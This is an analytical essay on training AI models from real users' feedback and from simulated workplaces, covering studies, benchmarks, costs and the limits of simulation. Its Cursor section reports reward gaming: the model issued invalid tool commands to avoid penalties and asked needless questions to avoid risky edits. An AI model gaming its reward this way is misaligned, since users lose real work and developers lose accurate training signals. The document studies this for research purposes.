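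Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the updated model and comparing them with others. Edits by the updated model stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not report the starting rates or the number of cycles behind these gains. The gains are useful for a commercial product but modest, and they came on top of training in simulated coding environments, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the main way to train such models. They added real users because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving it instructions.

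Composer also learned to earn rewards without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and the editing rate would have kept falling if Cursor had not changed the reward formula.

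Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely in this kind of training but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when the work isn't done. This is partly convincing, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score and nobody is waiting for the result. But Cursor caught the excess of questions by monitoring its own statistics, and the model had been getting good rewards from real users' sessions while avoiding their work. Training on real use therefore makes cheating harder only if the reward reflects users' annoyance.

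### Learning manners and learning skills

Most people never rate an answer, but many reply to it, and the reply often shows what was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn such replies into a training signal without a separate grader. They show the model the original request again, this time together with the user's later reply, and calculate how likely each token of the old answer now is. The advantage of token *i* is:

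*A*ᵢ = log(probability after seeing the reply / probability before seeing it)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of one of the extra words from 0.4 to 0.1, that word's advantage is log(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely next time. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

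The researchers trained four models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters on 14,000 real conversations that people had held with older OpenAI models. The largest, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of which answers a judge prefers, from 83.9% to 85.0% on following explicit instructions, and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a test of knowledge. The 4-billion-parameter version gained 8.2 points on the preference test but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding questions. When the researchers trained that smaller model only to imitate the answers in the logs, its preference score halved, so the useful information was evidently in the users' replies and not in the old answers.

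These gains are mostly in style. The method relies on the model recognising its mistake once it reads the complaint, so training largely teaches the model to do unasked what it could already do when told. Style can change quickly this way. In a separate experiment with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. A user's reply can also contain a fact that the model lacked, such as a change in a tax rule, but the experiments did not measure how much the models learned from such facts.

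Corrections contain more information than complaints, because the user supplies the right answer. When its model makes a suggestion, Tencent's Echo system records the code before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves on, then treats the code now between those two sections as the correct answer. A larger model trims this to the part the suggestion should have contained, and further checks remove bad code and passwords. Echo then trains the suggestion model to predict the trimmed version. With 50,000 such examples and a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months.

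Dong and colleagues treat this as a large gain in ability, but the share of all code that came from the model rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. That is a relative increase of 9%, compared with 39% for acceptance. The system trims suggestions so that a programmer can check them within seconds, and it trains the model to make no suggestion at some points, so part of the improvement probably resembles Tab's. But the model learned more than Tencent's habits, because acceptance among outside users rose from 25.0% to 37.6%.

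At 273 requests each, Tencent's 10,000 programmers make about 2.7 million requests a day, so 50,000 examples correspond to less than 2% of one day's requests. Engineers spent the five months improving how they extracted, filtered and mixed the data. This fits Reed's expectation that learning to use a new kind of data would take longer than recording it. It also gives some support to Forethought, because automated researchers could speed up data cleaning.

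Dong and colleagues go further and suggest recordings of unpublished expert work might eventually contribute more than pretraining on public text. They found accuracy on Python code kept improving as the training data grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. But code completion is a favourable case, because the programmer is responsible for the code, can usually tell whether it works, and writes the correct version within minutes. A town planner's edits to a model's report may be wrong, and the planner may not find out for years.

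### Larger gains from work that someone can check

Bigger improvements in skill have come from experiments with reliable checks. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, imitate what happens when people publish a model's successful answers and the developer trains the next model on them. Their model, Qwen3-4B, tried 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program kept only the shortest successful plan for each puzzle. The researchers trained the next generation on these plans and repeated the process five times. The number of solved puzzles rose by 196% in two domains and by 401% in the third.

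Most of the improvement came from selection. The model went from solving 52 of the blocks puzzles to solving 154 with selection, but only 79 without it. The last round with selection used 356 examples, while the version without it used 4,017. Later generations also solved puzzles that needed plans of up to about 35 steps, whereas the original model had mostly stopped at 20. This is a gain in capability, though the researchers measured it on the puzzles the model had practised on.

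Corrêa and colleagues prove that this process is a form of reinforcement learning. Give each attempt *y*ᵢ a reward *R*ᵢ of 1 if the plan works and 0 if it fails. A basic reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE then changes the model's weights in the direction:

average of *R*ᵢ × ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ)

Here π(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the attempt, and ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ) is the change in the weights that would raise it fastest. The terms for failed attempts are zero, so the update points in the same direction as ordinary training on the successful attempts alone. A developer that trains on web pages where people have posted their favourite AI answers is therefore already doing reinforcement learning, with a reward that nobody wrote down. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a reward could work against a model's safety training. These posts also bring some deployment data to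 laboratories through the public web, whatever the laboratories' privacy terms allow. However, people choose the answers they find impressive, whereas a program checks whether answers are correct.

In ordinary work, a user usually judges a single finished job, and only once. GRPO trains a model by comparing a group of attempts at the same task, so a single attempt gives it nothing to compare. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) create more attempts by saving a copy of the files before the job starts. After the user responds, the model tries the job seven more times, each in a separate copy. A frozen version of the original model writes a marking scheme based on the user's comments and uses it to score the new attempts. The model then trains on these attempts as a group.

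The researchers tested this on a stream of 1,800 research-assistance tasks and another of 2,000 office tasks, using Gemma4-E4B, a small model that a company could run itself. On new research tasks, the model's average score rose from 21.3 to 41.2, compared with 37.0 for a method that learned only from the single judged attempt. On new office tasks, it rose from 40.2 to 46.8, compared with 44.5. The model's average on seven general tests stayed at 52.9 after the office training, so the training did not noticeably damage its other abilities. In a shorter test of 20 training steps, the model still did better than its untrained version when the researchers made 80% of the feedback misleading.

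These results suggest that a fairly small amount of feedback can teach a model real skill. But the users were simulated, and each judged the work against a detailed marking scheme, which few real customers have. The method also needs a job that the model can repeat, so Tan and colleagues are in effect using one real job to build a small simulation. A model can restart a spreadsheet task from the same files, but a saleswoman can't have the same first conversation with a customer seven more times.

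In these experiments, real people's reactions mainly improved how well a model fitted its users' habits, while the large gains in skill came from programs and simulated users that could check the work. The studies are few and used different models, so the pattern may not hold. If it does, it supports the local claim, but in a way that is inconvenient for advocates of deployment, because user data would teach skills most effectively in work that is easy to check, where a laboratory could often have built its own practice tasks.

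### Where the loop breaks

Much of the data users leave behind doesn't help improve a model. Many users close the window without comment, and others copy an answer without revealing whether it was any good. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, describe a deeper difficulty they call the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma". A model can assess a correction fairly well if it agrees with most of what the model has already learned. When a correction conflicts with that learning, the model cannot distinguish valuable new knowledge from error, so the corrections that could improve it most are also the hardest to trust.

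Wang and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar corrections and measuring how far each group departs from what the model would have predicted. They train the main model directly on the unsurprising groups. They use the surprising ones to train a separate critic, which comments on the main model's drafts without changing the model itself. This limits the damage from bad advice, but it also prevents the main model from learning directly from the newest information. A company could instead ask an expert to check the surprising corrections, but this would make the loop slower and more expensive.

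Politeness causes a different problem, because it makes failure look like success. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested two very small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In most of the 127 runs, some of which lasted a simulated year, the smaller model shopped for simulated customers in an online store. When the judge had access to the true result, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed near that level. When the model judged its own work, its score rose almost as fast but then fell, averaging 5 after a year, even though the model could read the customers' comments.

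Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that read only the customers' reactions. Some customers thanked the model warmly for trying and left without buying anything, and the judge classified this as approval. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, when the model had trained on one to three of these polite goodbyes. An improved judge, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, kept four of five runs close to the best result for two weeks. However, it accepted only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, for reasons Kongsilp does not know.

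A judge that relies on customers' reactions cannot detect errors that the customers don't know about. In a second set of runs, the models handled airline, retail and telephone customers who could not see the company's database. Customers sincerely thanked the model for bookings it had got wrong, and 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Patients, tenants and small investors are often in the same position, since they can tell whether an adviser was pleasant but don't find out until much later whether the advice was good.

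These collapses don't show that commercial systems will collapse too. The models were tiny, the customers were simulated, and the shopping model mostly learned to complete a purchase at all. In the runs that relied on customers' reactions, the first night's training contained at most six lessons, so one bad lesson could dominate it. Cursor trains on billions of tokens at a time, and its model, Composer 2.5, is far larger, with 1.04 trillion parameters according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Large batches average out random mistakes in the feedback, but not mistakes that most users share, such as politeness.

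Even correct feedback can do harm, because training on new tasks can make a model lose older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In Kongsilp's customer-service runs, one group of models trained only on conversations that had truly succeeded. Training only on successes gives a model the most practice at what it already does well, and about three quarters of these conversations concerned airlines, where the models did best to begin with. The larger model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks, but fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks and from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which the model had never practised. The tests were small, and the retail change could be chance.

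Developers have partial remedies. Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) found in *Pioneer Agent* that simply retraining small models on noisy, artificial usage logs could lower their scores by up to 43 points. Their system mixes in examples from earlier training and rejects an update if the new model fails more than two test cases that the old one passed. It improved or preserved performance in all seven scenarios. Cursor also tests for regressions before each release. Such tests protect only the skills they cover, and a general model has far more skills than any company can test every five hours.

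These remedies work well enough for a single product, but nobody has shown that one model can learn thousands of jobs this way for years, as Patel's version of the argument requires. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, who had suggested the "hive mind" arrangement to Patel, said that if superintelligence had still not arrived by 2036, the most likely technical explanation would be unsolved continual learning together with a lasting sim-to-real gap. Millidge thought this outcome unlikely, and said that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice.

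Kongsilp proposes learning from what customers do instead of what they say. Customers may thank a model out of politeness or before they notice a mistake, whereas a product return or cancelled booking can reveal that something went wrong. But returns and cancellations arrive days or weeks after the job. By then, a model updated every five hours would have changed many times and would be training on the behaviour of a much older version, which Cursor built its fast cycle to avoid.

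## Rebuilding work as simulated environments

A simulated workplace removes the wait for returns and cancellations, because its builders decide in advance what counts as success. But somebody has to build the workplace, fill it with believable data and write down what good work looks like. Both Reed's argument and Forethought's reply depend on how much labour this takes for an ordinary job.

### The parts of an artificial workplace

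EchoStay is a copy of a holiday-letting website, one of twelve practice environments that Microsoft researchers describe in *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). It has working search, listings, availability and payment, and a database of 23 tables. The database starts with about 3,700 listings and 5,400 bookings, drawn from a public collection of real short-term lettings. A task might be to book a certain flat for three guests on given dates. The model clicks and types in a web browser, though in other environments a model sends commands straight to the software.

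When the model stops, the grader compares the database with the original copy and checks whether the right booking has appeared. A second language model makes the final comparison, so that an answer of $288 counts when the exact figure is $287.62. It is given only the outcome and the reference answer, not the first model's account of what it did. The last part is the reset, which gives every attempt its own copy of the database so that all attempts start from the same state.

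Developers don't train on the real site in large part because they can't reset it. Practice bookings would reach real hosts, and the site would block automated visitors long before they had made enough attempts. Developers also couldn't read the company's database to check whether a booking had gone through.

Starting data is harder to find for office work, because firms seldom publish their files. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data, had professionals create some by role-playing projects. For a test described in Vidgen, Mann and colleagues' *APEX-Agents* (2026), teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on each invented project. One expert played the customer, and the others played partners or analysts who sent emails, did research and wrote reports. Each project produced 166 files on average, and the model being tested works on them with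 nine applications, including mail, chat and spreadsheets. These files are closer than finished reports alone to the process traces that Reed finds missing.

Builders also have to make sure that the task is possible. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of construction-finance tasks, replays a known correct series of actions before any model runs, to check that it reaches the right result every time without making a forbidden change. Vidgen and colleagues instead asked experts who had not worked on the tasks to do 96 of the 480 from scratch, and found a minor fault in 10%.

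### A buyout model, from interview to training run

In a leveraged buyout, an investor buys a company mostly with borrowed money. A junior banker builds a spreadsheet to estimate how much debt the company can carry and how much the investor will earn by selling it. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), made for the data company Handshake AI, turns this and other banking jobs into 100 tasks.

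They first surveyed 129 bankers about what they would want from AI, interviewed eight for an hour each, and asked another 193 which tasks junior bankers do most and which matter most. They used the answers to set the mix of tasks. A banker with buyout experience then wrote a request like one from a real job, leaving some of the method and assumptions open, as a senior colleague would. The banker also supplied a data room, the folder of company documents that a buyer inspects. The model could also look up market prices and company filings.

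Next, the banker did the task. The 100 tasks took an average of five hours each, and the longest took 21. The banker then compared the finished spreadsheet with an AI model's attempt and wrote a marking scheme, or rubric, to catch the differences. A second banker reviewed everything, and two more had to approve it.

*FrontierFinance* (2026), another banking test, includes a detailed rubric for a buyout spreadsheet. The spreadsheet earns 25 points if every loan is the right size for the company's recent earnings and every rate and fee matches the instructions. It earns 15 if the sizes are right but one financing term is wrong. Another 25 points depend on putting all the assumptions in one labelled block, in blue type, with no numbers typed directly into formulas. By convention, the blue type shows the next banker which numbers to change.

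Rubrics in BankerToolBench average 150 pass-or-fail criteria, with weights from 1 for a nicety to 10 for something critical. The score is:

score = 100 × (total weight of criteria passed) / (total weight of all criteria)

Partial credit is important for training. Even GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models that Lau and colleagues tested in spring 2026, met all the critical criteria on only 2% of tasks. If tasks were graded only pass or fail, nearly every group of rollouts would consist of failures, and GRPO would have no score differences to learn from. With 150 criteria, a spreadsheet with working formulas scores higher than one with typed-in numbers, so training can reinforce the use of formulas. An AI agent opens the files and checks each criterion. It agreed with bankers 88.2% of the time, while bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time.

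To see whether the rubrics would work as a training signal, Lau and colleagues trained two small models on 80 tasks and tested them on the other 20. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 1% to 13%, and the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 3% to 12% or 14%, depending on the training method. These scores are still very low and the test was short, but the models trained on only 80 tasks, and the researchers found no sign that they had learned to cheat.

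OpenAI has run a similar project. It paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, according to *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025). Each had to submit one spreadsheet model a week, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Paying Ex-Investment Bankers $150 an Hour to Train Its AI*.

### What twelve simulated worlds taught a small model

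Echoverse gives a better idea of what practice in simulation can achieve. Ten of its 12 worlds simulate whole applications, including email, banking, health records and code hosting. The other two each drill a single skill, either choosing dates from a calendar or narrowing a search with filters. Pandya and colleagues had GPT-5.4 attempt the tasks and kept the 21,009 attempts that passed the graders. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to imitate those attempts.

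The small model's average success rate over fourteen tests rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4, and it beat GPT-5.4 at email and banking. However, twelve of the tests used the applications and kinds of control that the model had practised on. On live websites, reached through a service that avoids blocking, it improved only from 66.5% to 71.5% on one public test and from 40.5% to 43.4% on another. These two tests may understate what the model learned, because they mostly involve looking things up on public pages, while in the simulated worlds it practised work done behind a login.

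Pandya and colleagues attribute the gains more to the quality of the worlds than to their number. They call a world deep if a model can complete every workflow its tasks require and early choices limit later ones. To test whether depth matters, they built a shallow and a deep world for each of two live websites. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the model's success rate was 80% before training, 75% after shallow training and 85% after deep training. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it stayed at 48% after shallow training and rose to 65% after deep training. Each test had only a few dozen tasks, so the drop on Allrecipes may amount to only one or two tasks. The gain on Hugging Face is more convincing, partly because the model also ran out of steps less often.

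Targeting means building a simulated environment around the exact thing a model gets wrong. A model might find the right flat but fail to enter the dates, and another booking site would give it little extra practice at that. The researchers instead generated 100 web pages with date controls in different styles and 200 with filters. After training on both, a model's success rate rose from 34.0% to 57.3% on kinds of date control it had never seen, and from 62.8% to 84.8% on unfamiliar filter panels. This is good evidence that a few hundred generated pages can reduce a fault that someone can identify. The method is less useful for a fault like poor commercial judgement, which can't be reproduced in a single web page control.

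Repairing a simulated environment can matter as much as designing it. In EchoStay, a faulty control for the number of guests had made many bookings impossible. After two rounds of repairs, a model trained there scored 38.5%, compared with 16.2% before. But the repairs also changed the test tasks, so the two scores aren't fully comparable.

All these results come from imitation, which cannot teach a model to recover from mistakes that its teacher never makes. Pandya and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning in five of the worlds, and success on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. They also found that more demonstrations from the same worlds soon stopped helping on live websites. Going from 6,400 to about 20,000 left one score almost unchanged and lowered the other, while adding new worlds kept improving results. If that holds more widely, developers will have to keep building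 new worlds rather than collect more demonstrations from a few good ones.

### Letting a language model imagine the workplace

DreamGym, a system from researchers at Meta and several universities, avoids most of that building by having a language model stand in for the software (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*). The agent in training chooses an action, such as clicking a link. The language model predicts the likely result from the action, the task, the steps so far and a few similar recorded steps, and writes a description of the next page. At the end, the model marks the attempt as a success or failure. The agent learns from these simulated attempts by ordinary reinforcement learning.

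The same model invents new tasks, by varying those on which the agent's results are most mixed. If the agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, the value of a task is:

*V* = *p*(1 − *p*)

This is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The table gives results for one agent, Llama-3.1-8B, trained with GRPO on online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and website tasks (WebArena).

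| Training | Steps in the original environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment only | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Imagined only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Imagined, then original | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Imagined practice came close to practice in the original environment in two cases and did better in the third. Combining it with 5,000 steps in the original environment, or roughly 500 attempts, beat 80,000 such steps without imagined practice. The combination's advantage was less consistent with PPO, another training method. On WebShop, it scored 63.9% with PPO, while conventional training scored 64.2%. Chen and colleagues also report success rates above 30% on WebArena, but their results table lists rates of 9.1% to 14.5% after imagined practice.

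The zero in the table means that the agent had no contact with the original environment, but the model that simulated that environment had already trained on recorded steps from it. All three "real" environments are also simulations, built by other researchers. DreamGym therefore shows that a developer can get a lot of training from a modest stock of recordings, which supports Forethought's case that data shortages would be brief. It doesn't show that a model can simulate a job nobody has recorded. The model would have to rely on what people have written about the job, and Reed's complaint about learning chess from commentary would apply.

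### Mechanize and the plan to copy whole jobs

Mechanize set out to build simulated environments for all work. In announcing the company, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said its environments would capture "the full scope of what people do at their jobs", including long tasks without clear criteria for success, working with colleagues and coping with interruptions. The commercial attraction is that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year.

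Two months later the three founders proposed a more specific method, *replication training*, in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025). A model receives a detailed description of an existing program and has to write its own version. The grader gives both programs the same inputs and compares their outputs. If the original is an encryption tool, for example, the copy must produce exactly the same output from the same file and key. Copying a 10,000-line program would give a model practice at following long instructions, noticing its own errors and persisting.

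Barnett and colleagues estimate that this kind of training would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years to do. They start from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, those problems would take 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break. Using as much computing power for reinforcement learning as leading developers used for pretraining would require about a thousand times as much practice, or some 6,000 years. They round this up to 10,000 because nobody knows how often future models will repeat each task. The estimate is of how much practice would match a computing budget, and nobody has shown that this amount produces any particular level of skill.

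Ten thousand years is 88 million hours, less than 1% of the ten billion hours at the low end of Reed's guess for recreating the internet's programming material. People have also already done most of the work for software, because programs are plentiful, run on demand, and produce the outputs that a correct copy should match. Somebody still has to write tests that cover everything the original does, which Barnett and colleagues admit takes substantial engineering.

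Other work lacks some of these advantages. A model could rebuild a firm's accounts from last year's receipts and compare them with the audited version. But two good accountants may classify the same expense differently, so requiring an exact match would penalise good work, and the grader would need a rubric like the bankers'. Negotiation is even harder to simulate, because the record shows how the other side answered the offers it received, but not how it would have answered different ones. The builders would have to simulate the other side, and might get its behaviour wrong. Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training will be enough to automate all labour, and they warn that excellent AI programmers may still be poor managers. Replication training covers the part of the original plan where success is easiest to define.

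### What one task costs

A training task takes computing power to run as well as labour to build. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected a typical rollout to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4, each rollout would cost $7.50. A group of 64 rollouts would cost $480, and using the task in five training runs would bring the total to $2,400.

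In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave a much lower estimate of $0.10 to $1 for a long rollout. When a reader asked why this was so far below Mechanize's number, Greenblatt replied that companies also train on many smaller tasks, and that the prices they charge customers could easily be three times what the computing costs them. The table applies 64 rollouts and five uses to each assumption.

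| Assumption | One rollout | 64 rollouts | Five uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues' forecast of 500,000 tokens | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| The same at a third of the price | $2.50 | $160 | $800 |
| 100,000 tokens, the length they saw in August 2025 | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| Greenblatt's upper figure | $1.00 | $64 | $320 |
| Greenblatt's lower figure | $0.10 | $6.40 | $32 |

Shorter rollouts and the lower price together bring $7.50 down to $0.50, which is within Greenblatt's range. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how long a typical task is. The reader pointed out that hard programming tasks often run to millions of tokens, and Greenblatt accepted that the gap is smaller for those. Erdil and colleagues argue for using the customer price, because a company that trains on its own computers can't sell that computing time. This is sound only if the company could find buyers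 for all of it. At the low end of cost, *CFAgentBench* reports running three open models five times each on 40 tasks for $5.14, or less than a cent per attempt.

According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, laboratories mostly pay $200 to $2,000 for a task, and in rare cases $20,000. The application costs extra. A simple copy of a website sells for about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like the office chat program Slack. If a laboratory used the $300,000 copy for 300 tasks, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each. Buyers who want a task to themselves pay four or five times as much as those who share it.

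By Mechanize's figures, a laboratory usually spends less on a task than on the computing to train with it, while by Greenblatt's it often spends more. Erdil and colleagues argue that spending on tasks and on computing should rise together, since a $100 task that taught the model little would waste $2,400 of computing. Mechanize sells carefully made tasks, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the reasoning holds for anyone whose computing bill is that high.

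Expert work can cost far more than the usual price. The 172 bankers who made BankerToolBench spent over 5,700 hours on its 100 tasks, or about 57 hours per task. At OpenAI's rate of $150 an hour, that would be about $8,500 per task. Practice material needs less checking than a test that others will rely on, but even with half the hours, a buyout task would cost well over $2,000.

### Total spending

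Nobody outside the laboratories knows their total spending on environments. The most commonly quoted figure is the billion dollars that Anthropic discussed spending over a year, which Barber and Denain take from a September 2025 report in The Information. Actual purchases were much smaller at first. The investment firm Wing VC estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and expected laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026.

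The best recent figures are for expert data of all kinds. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, and by June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) cites these figures from The Information. Mercor has since moved further into environments. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds them (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that every job will need its own agents.

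Chinese developers buy from the same industry. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, though this figure also covers more than environments. Within China, a full recording of someone doing a piece of work can sell for about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500), according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅. The article also reports that AI companies have started testing whether such data improves their models, and have stopped buying from suppliers whose data was messy.

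Spending on environments is small compared with spending on computing. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is 25 times Mercor's annual rate of revenue from all its customers. Developers could therefore afford many more environments. Providing Mechanize's 10,000 years of practice through five-hour office tasks would require about 17.5 million tasks, at a cost of $3.5 billion to $35 billion at usual prices. But if each task took 57 hours of expert time to build, the work would occupy half a million people for a year. Greenblatt likewise expects spending on environments to stay around a tenth of spending on reinforcement learning compute, because companies can scale up computing much more easily. This is fairly good evidence that the speed of AI progress depends on how fast work can be rebuilt as environments,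 as long as rebuilding it takes so many people.

### What AI agents can build, and what they still ask experts

AI agents already do much of the work of building these environments. For Echoverse, people wrote short descriptions of typical situations, tasks and features. Agents turned these into a specification and a list of claims to check, for example that a cancelled meeting disappears from both calendars. Some agents wrote the software and its data, and others tested it by using the site and reading the database. A third group sorted the failures by cause, and a fourth fixed them. Once at least 95% of an environment's claims held, agents wrote and checked its tasks in much the same way. People supervised the whole process.

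Agents also find faults that people miss. A human tester would easily set the number of guests in EchoStay, but agents could not use the control, so their bookings kept the wrong number. Fixing the control raised the share of those bookings that could go through from 48% to 78%.

In 2025 Greenblatt thought AI systems would struggle to build good environments mostly by themselves, and guessed they might manage it in about three years. Echoverse appeared less than a year later. It doesn't settle whether AI systems can do this, because people still chose what to build and supervised the work, and its worlds copy familiar kinds of software. Careless use of AI also produces many bad environments. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that most people let AI write a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training.

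Experts are harder to replace when the software doesn't show whether the work is good. Any tester can see whether a booking has gone through, but only someone who has worked in a bank knows which mistakes would make a buyout model unusable. Even bankers found this hard to write down. Lau and colleagues' committees struggled to agree, and their rubrics differed haphazardly between similar tasks. The researchers then gave the bankers criteria drafted by a language model, templates for common jobs and target weights for each category. AI reviewers also checked drafts for duplicated or muddled criteria before people saw them. Bankers still chose the realistic requests, produced the model answers and decided which failures were critical.

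This division of labour may shift as models improve. *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (Foody, 2025) describes a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes by an AI agent. At first everyone found some, but six months later only 20 could. Foody's company, Mercor, then gave the agent more tools and set tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could contribute again. Foody concludes that demand for this labour, which Mercor sells, will last. The example also suggests that experts may need more hours per task to find something the model can't do, even as AI takes over the programming.

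Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. One wondered how to make sure that contractors weren't using language models themselves. If a laboratory doesn't notice this, it pays a banker for a model's answers instead of the banker's own judgement.

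## What simulations of work leave out

Simulations of some kinds of work leave out nothing that matters. A computer can use the rules of Go to work out the board after any move and determine who has won, so a program playing against itself is playing real Go. It doesn't need data on how people play, because a strategy that can match every possible opponent can also match people. In formal mathematics, a proof is valid if the proof checker accepts it, so a simulation can use the same test as real work. Software comes close, since a program runs in a laboratory's copy of a repository much as it would anywhere else, though the tests may not cover everything the maintainers want.

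These cases suggest four requirements for a simulation. It must respond to the model's actions, including ones nobody has tried, as the real situation would. Its situations must resemble those that come up at work. Its grader must rank results as the people who depend on them would. Its builders must be able to update it as fast as the real situation changes.

| What must be right | Go | Formal proof | A change to a program | A small shop |
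|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | The rules fix them | The checker gives them | Running the program gives most of them | Customers and suppliers decide them |
| Situations | Self-play produces them | Somebody has to choose the theorems | Old repositories supply many | They depend on the street, the season and the news |
| Score | Exact | Exact | Tests measure part of it | Profit, which may take months to become clear |
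| Stability | The rules stay the same | The rules stay the same | Libraries and standards change | Tastes, prices and competitors change |

Programs and shops have opposite weaknesses. A model that edits code sees the true consequences but gets an incomplete score, whereas a simulated shop can calculate profit to the cent from purchases that its builders made up. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, keep these two errors apart. One arises when the training situations, which may come from a simulated environment, differ from those that a model meets after release. The other arises when the training objective misstates what the developer wants. If a model does worse at work than in training, a simple sum divides the difference:

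score in simulation − real quality at work = (score in simulation − real quality in simulation) + (real quality in simulation − real quality at work)

Suppose the grader in a simulated office gives a model's work a score of 80. Experts who inspect the same work give it 60, and they would give the model's work in a real office 45. Of the 35-point gap, 20 points come from the grader's errors and 15 from differences between the simulation and a real office. A better marking scheme could remove the 20 points, but the builders would need to learn more about real offices to remove the other 15.

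### Knowledge that only markets produce

The argument that some of that knowledge is out of reach comes from a dispute about socialism. In "Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth" (1920), the economist Ludwig von Mises asked how a government that owned all the land and factories could decide whether to build a railway. Steel and machinery would have no prices if nobody bought or sold them, so the planners could not compare the railway's cost with its benefits.

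Friedrich Hayek gave the argument its best-known form in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to leave half empty, and it is scattered among too many people for a central office to gather it all. Prices summarise it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. In a 1968 lecture Hayek went further, describing competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody knew beforehand, including what customers want. His objection to central planning was that nobody had the numbers to put into the planners' equations. Faster computers don't supply those numbers, so the objection also applies to the argument the economist Oskar Lange, who favoured planning, made in an essay published posthumously in 1967, that a computer could solve the equations in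 less than a second.

Reed applies this argument to simulators, crediting Mises with the original point in a footnote. For example, a diner's choice between two new dishes doesn't exist until somebody offers both. Reed also cites the blogger Scott Alexander's remark that the only informative "RestaurantBench" would be trying to open and manage a real restaurant.

This argument covers two kinds of missing knowledge. Some of it is already known to somebody, like the half-empty ship, so a laboratory could pay for it. The rest can't be bought because nobody has it yet, such as how people will react to a dish that has never been cooked. A perfect simulator would lack only this second kind, and most jobs need little of it. A bookkeeper closing the accounts, for example, rarely has to predict how people will react to something new.

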